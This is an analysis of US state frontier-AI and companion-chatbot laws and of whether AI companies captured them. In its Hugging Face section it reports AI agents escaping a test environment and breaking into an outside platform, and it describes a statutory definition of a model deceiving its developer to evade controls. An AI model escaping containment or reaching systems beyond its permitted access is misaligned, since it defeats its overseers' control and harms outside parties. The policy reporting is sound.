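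Some opponents of regulation have objections beyond the risk to competition. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that governments are badly placed to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe because officials have little reason to think beyond their terms of office. An official who is about to leave has no asset to sell, and so lacks the incentive that leads a retiring farmer to keep the soil fertile to protect the farm's sale price.

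Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, replied that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong and may be captured, but favour it because they expect an unregulated race to build AI that surpasses humans to end worse. Kokotajlo compared regulating to operating on a patient who would probably die without surgery. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that supporters had written very little about how capture might increase the danger. Ngo thought some of their proposals could lead to totalitarian control, or put governments in charge of technical work that companies would do better.

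Kokotajlo conceded more about the risk of capture than most defenders of regulation do. He had considered it the most likely outcome, and he left OpenAI partly because he feared that rules based on testing and safeguards would end up slowing everyone except the largest companies. He therefore supported only some kinds of AI regulation. At minimum, he wanted companies to be required to tell the public what their most advanced internal systems can do and to publish the case for believing them safe. At most, he wanted a single international project under the United Nations. He also thought a complete pause would be harder to capture than a complicated rule because it leaves fewer details to manipulate.

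This reply is strongest for disclosure rules, which cost a small developer relatively little and reduce the gap in knowledge that Metcalf worries about. It is weaker for the United Nations project, which would put all the most advanced research under one authority and make that authority extremely valuable to capture. Whether intervention is worth the risk depends on how likely a catastrophe is without it, and Kokotajlo and his critics strongly disagreed about that likelihood.

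### Public experts and licensed private regulators

Governments could also rely less on companies for knowledge. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society with funding from outside industry. The source of funding matters because companies have paid for some technical posts in government. A former congressional staffer told them that expert advisers sometimes make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely, which could reflect better judgment, industry's influence or both. Public institutes also need to publish their test results. Yew and Judge note that Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) often kept its results confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether companies had acted on them.

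R Street prefers to leave most of the work to private organisations, such as insurers and standards bodies, that compete to vouch for AI systems. It reasons that an organisation that gave careless assurances would lose its reputation and customers, and offers credit-rating agencies as a model. Yew and Judge use the same agencies as a warning, because the banks that sold bonds also paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a strong incentive to rate the bonds generously. The ratings failures before the 2008 financial crisis suggest that relying on reputation to keep assurances honest can be slow and expensive.

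Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, had proposed something between the two. Jack Clark, whom Sacks later attacked, worked at OpenAI at the time. Governments would set the results that AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to make sure they achieved them. The private regulators would compete, as in Ball's later version, but every AI company would have to hire one. The government could revoke the licence of a regulator that was too lenient.

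*Both eyes open* (2023) models a market of private regulators and warns against paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Suppose a good new test costs $500,000 to develop and each violation it finds earns $100,000. Once companies know about the test, they behave well while it is in use. If it then finds only two violations, the regulator loses $300,000 even though the test worked, and has no reason to develop another. In the model, it works better to pay regulators regularly and withhold the money when they miss something they should have found. This requires a government that can recognise a missed danger, so a regulatory market still depends on public expertise.

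### Which steps have evidence

The first step of the charge is true of some developers at some times. OpenAI asked for licensing and Anthropic supported state laws, but most of the largest developers fought SB 1047, and industry donors have put far more money into opposing state rules than Anthropic has into supporting safeguards. The second step is true of nearly every rule. The third step is weak for laws with high thresholds, and stronger for licences and for duties that no open-weight developer could meet.

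The fourth step therefore depends on the rule. A licensing requirement might well have entrenched the leading developers. Nobody has shown that the milder rules Anthropic supported reduced competition or were intended to. There is much more evidence that companies have tried to weaken rules, but proving that this amounts to capture also requires showing harm to the public, and the studies so far have counted only attempts at influence.

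## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December, after legislators agreed to change it, and she signed the rewritten version by April 2026. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. All three laws cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Much of the wording is identical across the three laws.

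The laws aim to prevent catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. They cover catastrophes that a model could cause by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The laws rely mainly on disclosure. New York and Illinois also require the largest developers to register, but none of the three laws lets an official block the release of a model.

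The table is based on the statutes as published in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | same | same |
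| "Large" developers, with extra duties | revenue above $500 million in the previous year | same | same |
| Published safety framework | large developers | large developers | large developers, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | none | none | large developers, from 2028 |
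| Whistleblower protection | yes | none | yes |
| Registration and fees | none | large developers, renewed every two years | large developers, renewed every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, apart from the duties marked 2028 |

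A safety framework is a document in which the developer explains how it tests for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Each law lists ten such topics. The developer decides what to promise under each one, and the state can fine it for breaking those promises.

### What two developers would owe

Suppose two developers, one with $50 million in yearly revenue and the other with $5 billion, each train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the chip prices assumed earlier for the EU's threshold, each training run would cost about $140 million. That is nearly three times the smaller company's yearly revenue, so it would need investors to pay for its run.

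| Duty once all three laws apply in full | $50 million in revenue | $5 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Short public report on each new model | yes | yes, with summaries of risk tests |
| Reports of critical incidents | yes | yes |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | yes | yes |
| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois | California and Illinois, with an anonymous reporting channel |
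| Safety framework | no | all three states |
| Summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months | no | all three states |
| Registration and fees | no | New York and Illinois |
| Outside audit | no | Illinois |
| Fines under these laws | none | up to $1 million or $3 million per violation |

The smaller company's public report has to include only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A system card, the longer document that developers often publish about a new model, is enough if it includes those facts. All three states reserve their fines for large developers, so a smaller company faces little penalty for failing to meet its duties, although whistleblowers in California can sue.

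If the larger company spent $5 million a year on its framework, staff and audit, that would be 0.1% of its revenue. The same amount would be 10% of the smaller company's revenue, but the laws don't require the smaller company to spend it. A start-up that trains a smaller model has no direct compliance costs, but it might pay indirectly if it builds its product on the large developer's model and the developer raises its prices to cover the cost. A 0.1% increase would add $1 to a $1,000 bill.

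These three laws therefore do not put the burden on small firms. They are also easier on small developers than the EU's AI Act, which imposes its heaviest duties on any company that crosses a single computing threshold, regardless of revenue. As computing gets cheaper, companies that pass 10²⁶ operations will face only the lighter duties until their revenue passes $500 million.

New York adopted this design when it rewrote its law. The original RAISE Act applied to models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The $50 million company's model would have met both conditions, so copying California's revenue test probably spared similar companies the heavier duties.

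California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that sparing smaller companies has a drawback, because those companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

### Growing past $500 million

A developer counts as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that first passes that figure in 2028 becomes a large developer on January 1, 2029. It immediately needs a published framework in all three states, and it has to register in New York and Illinois. It also becomes liable to fines. Illinois's audit requirement begins 90 days after the company becomes a large developer.

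If the extra duties cost $5 million a year, they would take about 1% of the revenue of a company just over the threshold, ten times the share for the $5 billion company. Trebbi and colleagues found a similar peak among American firms that had just outgrown their exemptions. But 1% is unlikely to make a company limit its growth. If half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, $10 million in new sales would cover the cost. The company can also anticipate crossing the threshold and write its framework in advance.

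The revenue test counts affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory owned by a large corporation is treated as large. It also counts revenue unrelated to AI, so a bank or retailer that trained its own frontier model would have all the duties from the start.

Fixed maximum fines also take a larger share of revenue from the smaller of the large developers. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million in revenue and 0.02% of $5 billion. The EU avoids this by linking its largest fines to worldwide revenue. Even the maximum American fines are so small for the largest developers that bad publicity probably deters them more than the money.

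California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. If California raised its thresholds and New York and Illinois did not, a developer could count as large in those two states but not in California.

### Do the three laws conflict?

Lawyers have called the three laws both a de facto national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) and an "emerging patchwork" (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both descriptions are partly true, because the laws differ but a developer can comply with all three at once. It can report every incident within 72 hours, publish one framework for all three states and commission one audit to satisfy Illinois law.

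Each extra state still adds some cost. A developer has to deal with California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. Illinois also requires machine-readable risk summaries. These are small tasks for a company with $500 million in revenue.

The registration fees could matter more. New York and Illinois will divide the cost of administering their laws among the large developers in "pro rata" shares, but neither statute says how to calculate the shares. If a state spent $6 million a year and divided it equally among six developers, each would pay $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.02% for one with $5 billion. Shares proportional to revenue would avoid this disparity.

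The laws could diverge because New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without a vote in the legislature. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), New York and California would let developers follow a federal standard in place of state rules only for incident reporting. Illinois would accept a federal standard more broadly, but only if it required audits at least as strict as the state's. A federal standard without audits could therefore replace incident reporting rules in New York and California but none of the rules in Illinois.

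Other states have started to copy parts of these laws. Connecticut's SB 5, a broader AI law, protects whistleblowers at frontier developers and uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million.

### OpenAI's plan for states to copy one another

OpenAI (2025) encouraged this convergence. In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, the company wrote to the state recommending that it avoid requirements that duplicated or contradicted those of other democratic governments. OpenAI noted that it intended to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which already addressed many of the same issues.

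By 2026 OpenAI called its approach "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, argues that a single national law would be best, but that states can create a national standard themselves by passing laws that mirror one another (Lehane, 2026). He wants states to keep to three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warns that extra provisions would create a patchwork of laws that diverts money from safety, especially at start-ups and small companies. The thresholds in the three existing laws leave those companies with few or no obligations, so his warning makes sense only for future laws without similar thresholds.

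Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reports that Lehane modelled the plan on the technology industry's success with data privacy. Congress never passed a general privacy law, and lobbyists persuaded many states to adopt nearly identical ones. Privacy campaigners widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because people could not sue over violations. People cannot sue under the frontier laws either, since only the state can seek fines. But Lehane says OpenAI wants relatively strong rules this time because the public is turning against AI. He thinks California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate anyway, and the company could influence only what kind of rules they chose.

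Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, though they have only about 20% of the population (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). A developer would be unlikely to give up that much of the market to avoid writing a framework. Once it has written one, the framework applies to the models it sells everywhere.

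### Did OpenAI weaken the earlier laws?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, told Politico that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken SB 1047 and SB 53. He also said the company had weakened New York's law, mainly by pressing Hochul to bring it close to California's. Calvin is not neutral, since Encode co-sponsored SB 53 and OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on the bill.

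SB 53 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. An earlier version required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law does not require them. A later analysis by the California Legislature lists other changes, including cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and keeping developers' assessments of internal risks confidential.

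Neither analysis identifies OpenAI as the cause, and many other groups wanted changes. The California State Assembly listed the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group among the bill's opponents. The trade association TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it, while Anthropic supported it.

Lehane said that OpenAI's lobbyists were particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors. He thought Newsom and Hochul were especially sensitive to the risk that their states would lose part of the AI economy if a law was too strict. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that the governor's decisions on AI "are not engineered by any one stakeholder" and called any other suggestion false and insulting to the many people who had worked on the laws. Hochul's office did not respond to Politico.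 Hochul's official reason for the rewrite was that the original bill would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

### The rival bills in Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois in the spring of 2026 (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability if their models killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did more than $1 billion in damage. The protection would have covered only developers that had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill included no way to enforce the plan.

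Suppose a developer carelessly skipped a routine test and its model then helped someone release a biological weapon. SB 3444 would probably have prevented the victims from suing the developer, because carelessness usually falls short of recklessness. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

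Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection and to report incidents. SB 3261 also made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic thus took the stricter side in Illinois, as it had the year before when it supported SB 53 against much of the industry. Both positions are consistent with a strategy of raising the standard with each new state law, and also with Anthropic's public arguments about the dangers of AI. Anthropic could have had both motives.

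Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which was neither company's first choice. It requires audits but has no liability shield and no section on children. Representative Daniel Didech, who later sponsored SB 315 in the House, had already included audits in his *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a House bill that resembled SB 3261.

Both companies supported SB 315. Calvin told Politico he was pleasantly surprised, because he had expected OpenAI to press Illinois for a law like California's and New York's, without audits. He thought the company's earlier approach had been "extremely reactive and haphazard", and that its position in Illinois looked more like a deliberate change of course. The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

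TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards or certification. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) calculates that delaying the audits until 2028 gives auditors about a year and a half to develop the expertise. Companies in Europe had a similar problem preparing for the AI Act's high-risk rules when the technical standards were late.

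An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has met the law's requirements and followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the bill, told Capitol News Illinois that a company could follow its framework fully and still release something dangerous. He wants outside experts to judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release.

To keep auditors independent, the law bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has the same reason to be lenient that credit-rating agencies had.

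### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, and within days Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes.

SB 53 did not require a report or allow a fine, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This is probably because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but this counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

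New York and Illinois copied that definition almost word for word. Their laws had not yet taken effect in July, but even if they had, their 72-hour deadlines would not have applied to the break-in because it fell outside the definition. When states copy a law's definition, an incident that it misses can go uncovered in all of them. Three separately written definitions would have cost developers more to follow, but one of them might have covered the break-in.

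In August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, including stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The company said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought preventing harm might be only part of its intention. OpenAI had to strengthen its own security after the break-in anyway, and a law would make competitors do the same. But at least two competitors had just reported escapes of their own, so the public also had a good reason to want such a law.

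On September 9, Lehane announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI was endorsing four more California bills. All four became law within the month.

| Bill | What it does | Signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | sets criteria for independent organisations that assess AI systems | September 9 |
| AB 1405 | creates a state register of AI auditors, due by January 1, 2029 | September 9 |
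| SB 1119 | protects children who use companion chatbots | September 10 |
| AB 1864 | makes companies that sell synthetic genetic material screen orders and customers | September 30 |

The dates come from StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) and the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Newsom signed the first two on the day OpenAI announced its support, so the announcement cannot have helped them pass the legislature. The break-in had exposed a gap in incident reporting, but none of the four is mainly about that.

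OpenAI did address that gap in its requests to Congress. It asked for a federal requirement to give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and for mandatory alignment tests before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Such tests are closer to the licence that Sam Altman proposed in 2023 than to anything in the three state laws. Like a licence, they could delay newcomers, depending on who runs them and how long they take.

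California's new register of auditors could also make the states' rules diverge. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors can audit compliance with California law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The immediate effect on frontier developers is small because SB 53 still requires no audit. If California adds an audit requirement, an auditor that meets both states' conditions could serve both California and Illinois. A developer would have to pay twice only if one state refused to accept the other's auditors, as happens to European toy makers.

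New York may be able to respond to the break-in fastest, because its new office can add reporting requirements by regulation. If the office required reports of smaller incidents, developers could send them to New York alone and still obey the California and Illinois laws. The three states' rules would be less uniform but still compatible.

California also sued OpenAI over the break-in on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Since SB 53 did not cover the incident, the case presumably rests on other law. A company that helps to write a mild statute is still subject to other laws, and a lawsuit can lead to much larger payments than SB 53's $1 million fine. In Illinois, SB 3444 would have protected companies from such liability, though only for disasters much larger than this one.

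### Harmonisation, capture or both?

The three laws are harmonised, and so far the smallest developers have benefited. It is harder to decide whether OpenAI also captured them. Lehane has openly described the company's aims and lobbying, which is strong evidence of the intent and action that Carpenter and Moss require for capture. The California and New York laws are also closer to what OpenAI wanted than their earlier versions were.

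Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI, rather than the trade associations or the governors' own economic worries, caused particular changes. It is also unclear how much the public lost. Even a $10 million fine would have been only 0.2% of a company's $5 billion revenue, and California's audits would not have started until 2030. If the changes did harm the public, this would be what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because people are probably safer with these laws than with none.

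The outcome in Illinois is evidence against capture. OpenAI supported a liability shield there in early spring, but the state ended up requiring audits without granting a shield. OpenAI's later support for the audits could be an attempt to raise rivals' costs, though its main rivals can afford an auditor as easily as it can.

The larger concern is that lobbying could become more effective if more states follow the plan. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that firms tend to lobby less when several agencies regulate them. But if states copy one another, a company that influences the first state's law also influences the rest, which gives it a strong reason to lobby a handful of governors. Copying could spread improvements just as quickly, and the definition of a critical safety incident is an obvious thing to improve first.

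## Companion chatbot laws passed after teenage suicides

A companion chatbot is an AI system that simulates a continuing personal relationship with its user. American states began to regulate these chatbots in 2025, after parents blamed them for teenagers' suicides. The frontier laws put their heaviest duties on a few large developers, whereas companion chatbot laws mostly apply to anyone who offers one to the public, including a start-up that builds on another company's model.

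### From the first lawsuits to twelve states

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets people chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into an intense emotional relationship and that the app did too little to protect children. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to end his life. OpenAI denies responsibility. Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September.

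By March 2026 there were 13 such lawsuits, most of them brought by parents, according to *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Character.AI and Google settled theirs in January 2026, according to Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026), so no court decided whether a chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death. The lawsuits still influenced legislators. The plaintiffs objected to designs that foster emotional dependence and to missing age checks and parental controls, and the Future of Privacy Forum found the same concerns in many of the bills that followed.

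New York passed the first companion chatbot law in its May 2025 budget, before the Raines sued. California's SB 243 was also under way before Adam Raine died, but its author, Senator Steve Padilla, said the death brought the issue especially close to home (Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*). Governor Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, saying it could lead to "a total ban" on AI use by minors. That bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, blamed the veto on a late surge of lobbying by social media companies. Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* found some merit in her claim, though the amounts were hard to verify.

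The Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by companies including Google, Apple and Amazon, had argued that almost any AI tool would fit AB 1064's definition of a companion. A coalition of AI start-ups repeated the argument in advertisements (Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*). Children's groups were also dissatisfied with SB 243. James Steyer of Common Sense Media said industry pressure had "heavily watered down" the law and called it "basically a Nothing Burger" (The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*).

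In 2026 legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Both parties took part, and Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska were among the Republican-led states that passed laws. Eleven states had companion chatbot laws by June, and Hawaii soon became the twelfth. Gluck and Fryc (2026), who compile the tracker, count 15 states because they include narrower laws in Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

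California and New York then passed second, stricter laws. Newsom signed California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026, after it passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4 (California State Senate). Governor Hochul signed New York's law on October 28. It bars companion chatbots from using 12 kinds of "unsafe" features with anyone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

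### Five laws compared

The table combines each state's older and newer laws. California's part follows the text of Adam's Law in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Much of the rest comes from Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) and Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026).

| State | What the definition covers | Repeated reminders that the chatbot is AI | Age checks | Who may sue |
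|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | periodically, for children | required, unless every user gets a child's protections | injured users, parents and public prosecutors |
| New York | chatbots that remember the user, ask unprompted emotional questions and discuss personal matters | every 3 hours, for everyone | required, by more than one method | attorney general |
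| Washington | human-like chatbots able to sustain a relationship | every 3 hours for adults, hourly for known minors | none | consumers and attorney general |
| Oregon | chatbots designed to simulate a relationship that also do the three things on New York's list | every 3 hours, for known or suspected minors | none | injured users |
| Idaho | public services that mainly simulate human conversation | every 3 hours, for minors | none | the bill limited private lawsuits in March 2026 |

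New York's first law has applied since November 2025 and SB 243 since January 2026. Washington's law, Oregon's law and New York's second law take effect on January 1, 2027. Idaho's law and most of Adam's Law take effect in July 2027.

All twelve states require companies to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. Oregon also requires further help, based on clinical best practice, for users who keep expressing such thoughts after a referral. Under Adam's Law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat to a child must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

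The protections for minors vary more. New York's first law had none. Washington and Oregon restrict sexual content and manipulation. In Oregon, for example, a chatbot should not make a child feel guilty for ending a conversation. Adam's Law lists 14 behaviours that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent, including excessive flattery, simulated romance and claims to be conscious. Its default settings limit a child to an hour of chat at a time and two hours a day, and prevent the chatbot from using memories of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change those settings. As of March 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum had found no bill that set session limits.

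States have also begun to require age checks. SB 243 protected users whom a company "knows" to be minors, but the law firm ZwillGen noted that this left unclear when a company counts as knowing. A company that did not ask users' ages could claim not to know them. Adam's Law requires companies either to use age information from the phone's operating system or app store, or to treat every user as a child. Colorado and Georgia require companies to make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, though Georgia's requirement depends on the risk of sexually explicit content.

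Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including its three-hour reminders, and the duties replacing them start on July 1, 2027. California laws normally take effect on January 1, so the state may have neither set of duties for six months.

### How one product can be covered in one state and exempt in another

*Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts definitions of a companion chatbot into three models. Capability definitions, like California's, depend on whether a system could act as a companion, however the company markets it. Behaviour definitions, like New York's, depend on what the system does in conversation. Intent definitions, like the one in the GUARD Act proposed in Congress, depend on whether the developer designed or marketed the system as a companion. In February, Gluck and Fryc grouped Washington's bill with New York's model, but the law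 that passed is worded more like California's.

The laws in Idaho, Colorado, Iowa and Nebraska are broader than any of these models. They apply to publicly available services that mainly simulate human conversation, even if those services weren't designed to sustain a relationship, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

Three hypothetical chatbots all remember past interactions with their users. The first is a general assistant that only answers questions. The second is an innkeeper in a fantasy game who asks players how they feel about their quest but cannot discuss anything outside the game. The third is a shop's customer-service bot that chats warmly with customers.

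| Product | California | New York | Washington | Oregon | Idaho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant with memory | probably covered | probably exempt | probably covered | probably exempt | covered |
| Game innkeeper | exempt | possibly covered | exempt | exempt | probably exempt |
| Friendly customer-service bot | unclear | probably exempt | probably covered | probably exempt | probably exempt |

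These answers are based on a reading of each state's definition, using the 2025 law for New York, and a court could disagree. The assistant falls outside New York's and Oregon's definitions because it never raises an emotional subject. If an update made it ask whether the user was still worried about an exam, both states' laws would probably cover it. Even California's answer is uncertain, because SB 243's wording leaves it unclear whether general-purpose systems are covered (Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*).

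California, Washington and Oregon exempt chatbots confined to a video game. Gluck and Fryc list no exemption for games under New York's model, so whether it covers a chatbot playing an innkeeper in a game depends on whether talk about a quest counts as personal. If the innkeeper could also discuss the player's school day, it would lose its exemption in California and Washington.

All five states exempt a customer-service bot that only tracks orders. Washington withdraws the exemption if the bot sustains a relationship and is likely to provoke an emotional response. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, warns that a chatbot meant to build brand loyalty could easily meet that description. California exempts bots used only for customer service, but it is hard to say when friendly conversation becomes another use.

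Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that Idaho's bill, as it stood in March 2026, exempted chatbots inside another service. If that exemption became law, an assistant with its own app would have to comply, while the same assistant inside a search engine or social network might not.

### One strict national version, with one possible conflict

A company can avoid working out which definition it meets by treating its chatbot as a companion in every state and building one version to the strictest rules. That version would tell every user at the start that it is AI and repeat the reminder hourly, which also satisfies every three-hour rule. It would check ages by both New York's and California's methods, and treat a user as a child if any method indicated that they were one. It would use Oregon's crisis protocol and California's time limits. Adults would have the minor annoyance of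 seeing three reminders every three hours, where most states require one or none.

The two states' laws are most likely to conflict over record-keeping. California requires a company to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years once it has warned a parent of an imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. When Hochul signed New York's second law, she said chatbots would no longer be allowed "to keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health" (LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Unless New York exempts safety records, no single policy satisfies both states, and a company would have to sort records by where the child lives. This is manageable for software that already knows its users' locations. New York also requires companies to delete data used to check a person's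 age, but this need not conflict with California's rule, which covers conversations.

Connecticut's rule is compatible with the others but may be the hardest to meet while still serving teenagers. Most states require reasonable measures to prevent harmful output. Connecticut forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A persistent user can get a general-purpose model to produce almost anything, so the safest way to comply may be to keep minors out. AB 1064 took a similar approach, and Newsom vetoed it because he feared it would lead to a total ban on minors' use. If companies adopt one policy for the whole country, Connecticut's law could have much the same effect on Californian teenagers.

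### Patchwork or consensus

The state companion chatbot laws share a structure: disclosure and crisis protocols for all users, plus extra protections for minors. In spring 2026, most observers expected the laws to diverge. The Future of Privacy Forum saw early signs of a patchwork, and in April Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) described "significant divergence" in specific requirements. By June, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found a "growing consensus", and Eichen and Leong, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, judged the laws "more alike than they are different".

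The forecast was right about definitions, which Eichen and Leong also call the most important variation, but the later finding was right that the main duties are compatible. The differences therefore cost companies mostly in legal advice and in applying strict rules everywhere, as with electric bicycle motors, and much less in building separate products.

But the June assessments came before Adam's Law and New York's second law. California now requires risk assessments, audits and parental controls, while New York bans categories of behaviour. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that New York's bans are broadly worded, and that it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company might pass California's audit and still be unsure whether a sympathetic reply is legal in New York, where fines can reach $25,000 per violation.

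### What the large companies wanted

Industry may have helped produce the consensus. In March 2026 Transformer examined bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that closely resembled Oregon's law but differed in three ways that suited companies. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots inside other services, all limited victims' lawsuits, and careful wording meant companies had to treat users as minors in fewer circumstances. Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska.

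The similar wording suggests coordination, but nobody has shown who wrote it. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he had seen no model bill, though Google had been consistent about what it wanted. Some safety advocates called the wording on minors a loophole. The Chamber of Progress objected to it because it thought Hawaii's version could force companies to check users' ages or collect too much data about them. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Google's support is evidence of action, and the exemptions would be corrosive capture if they left children less safe. Legislators were still amending the bills. Proving capture would require the final laws and evidence of what an exempt chatbot did that a covered one could not.

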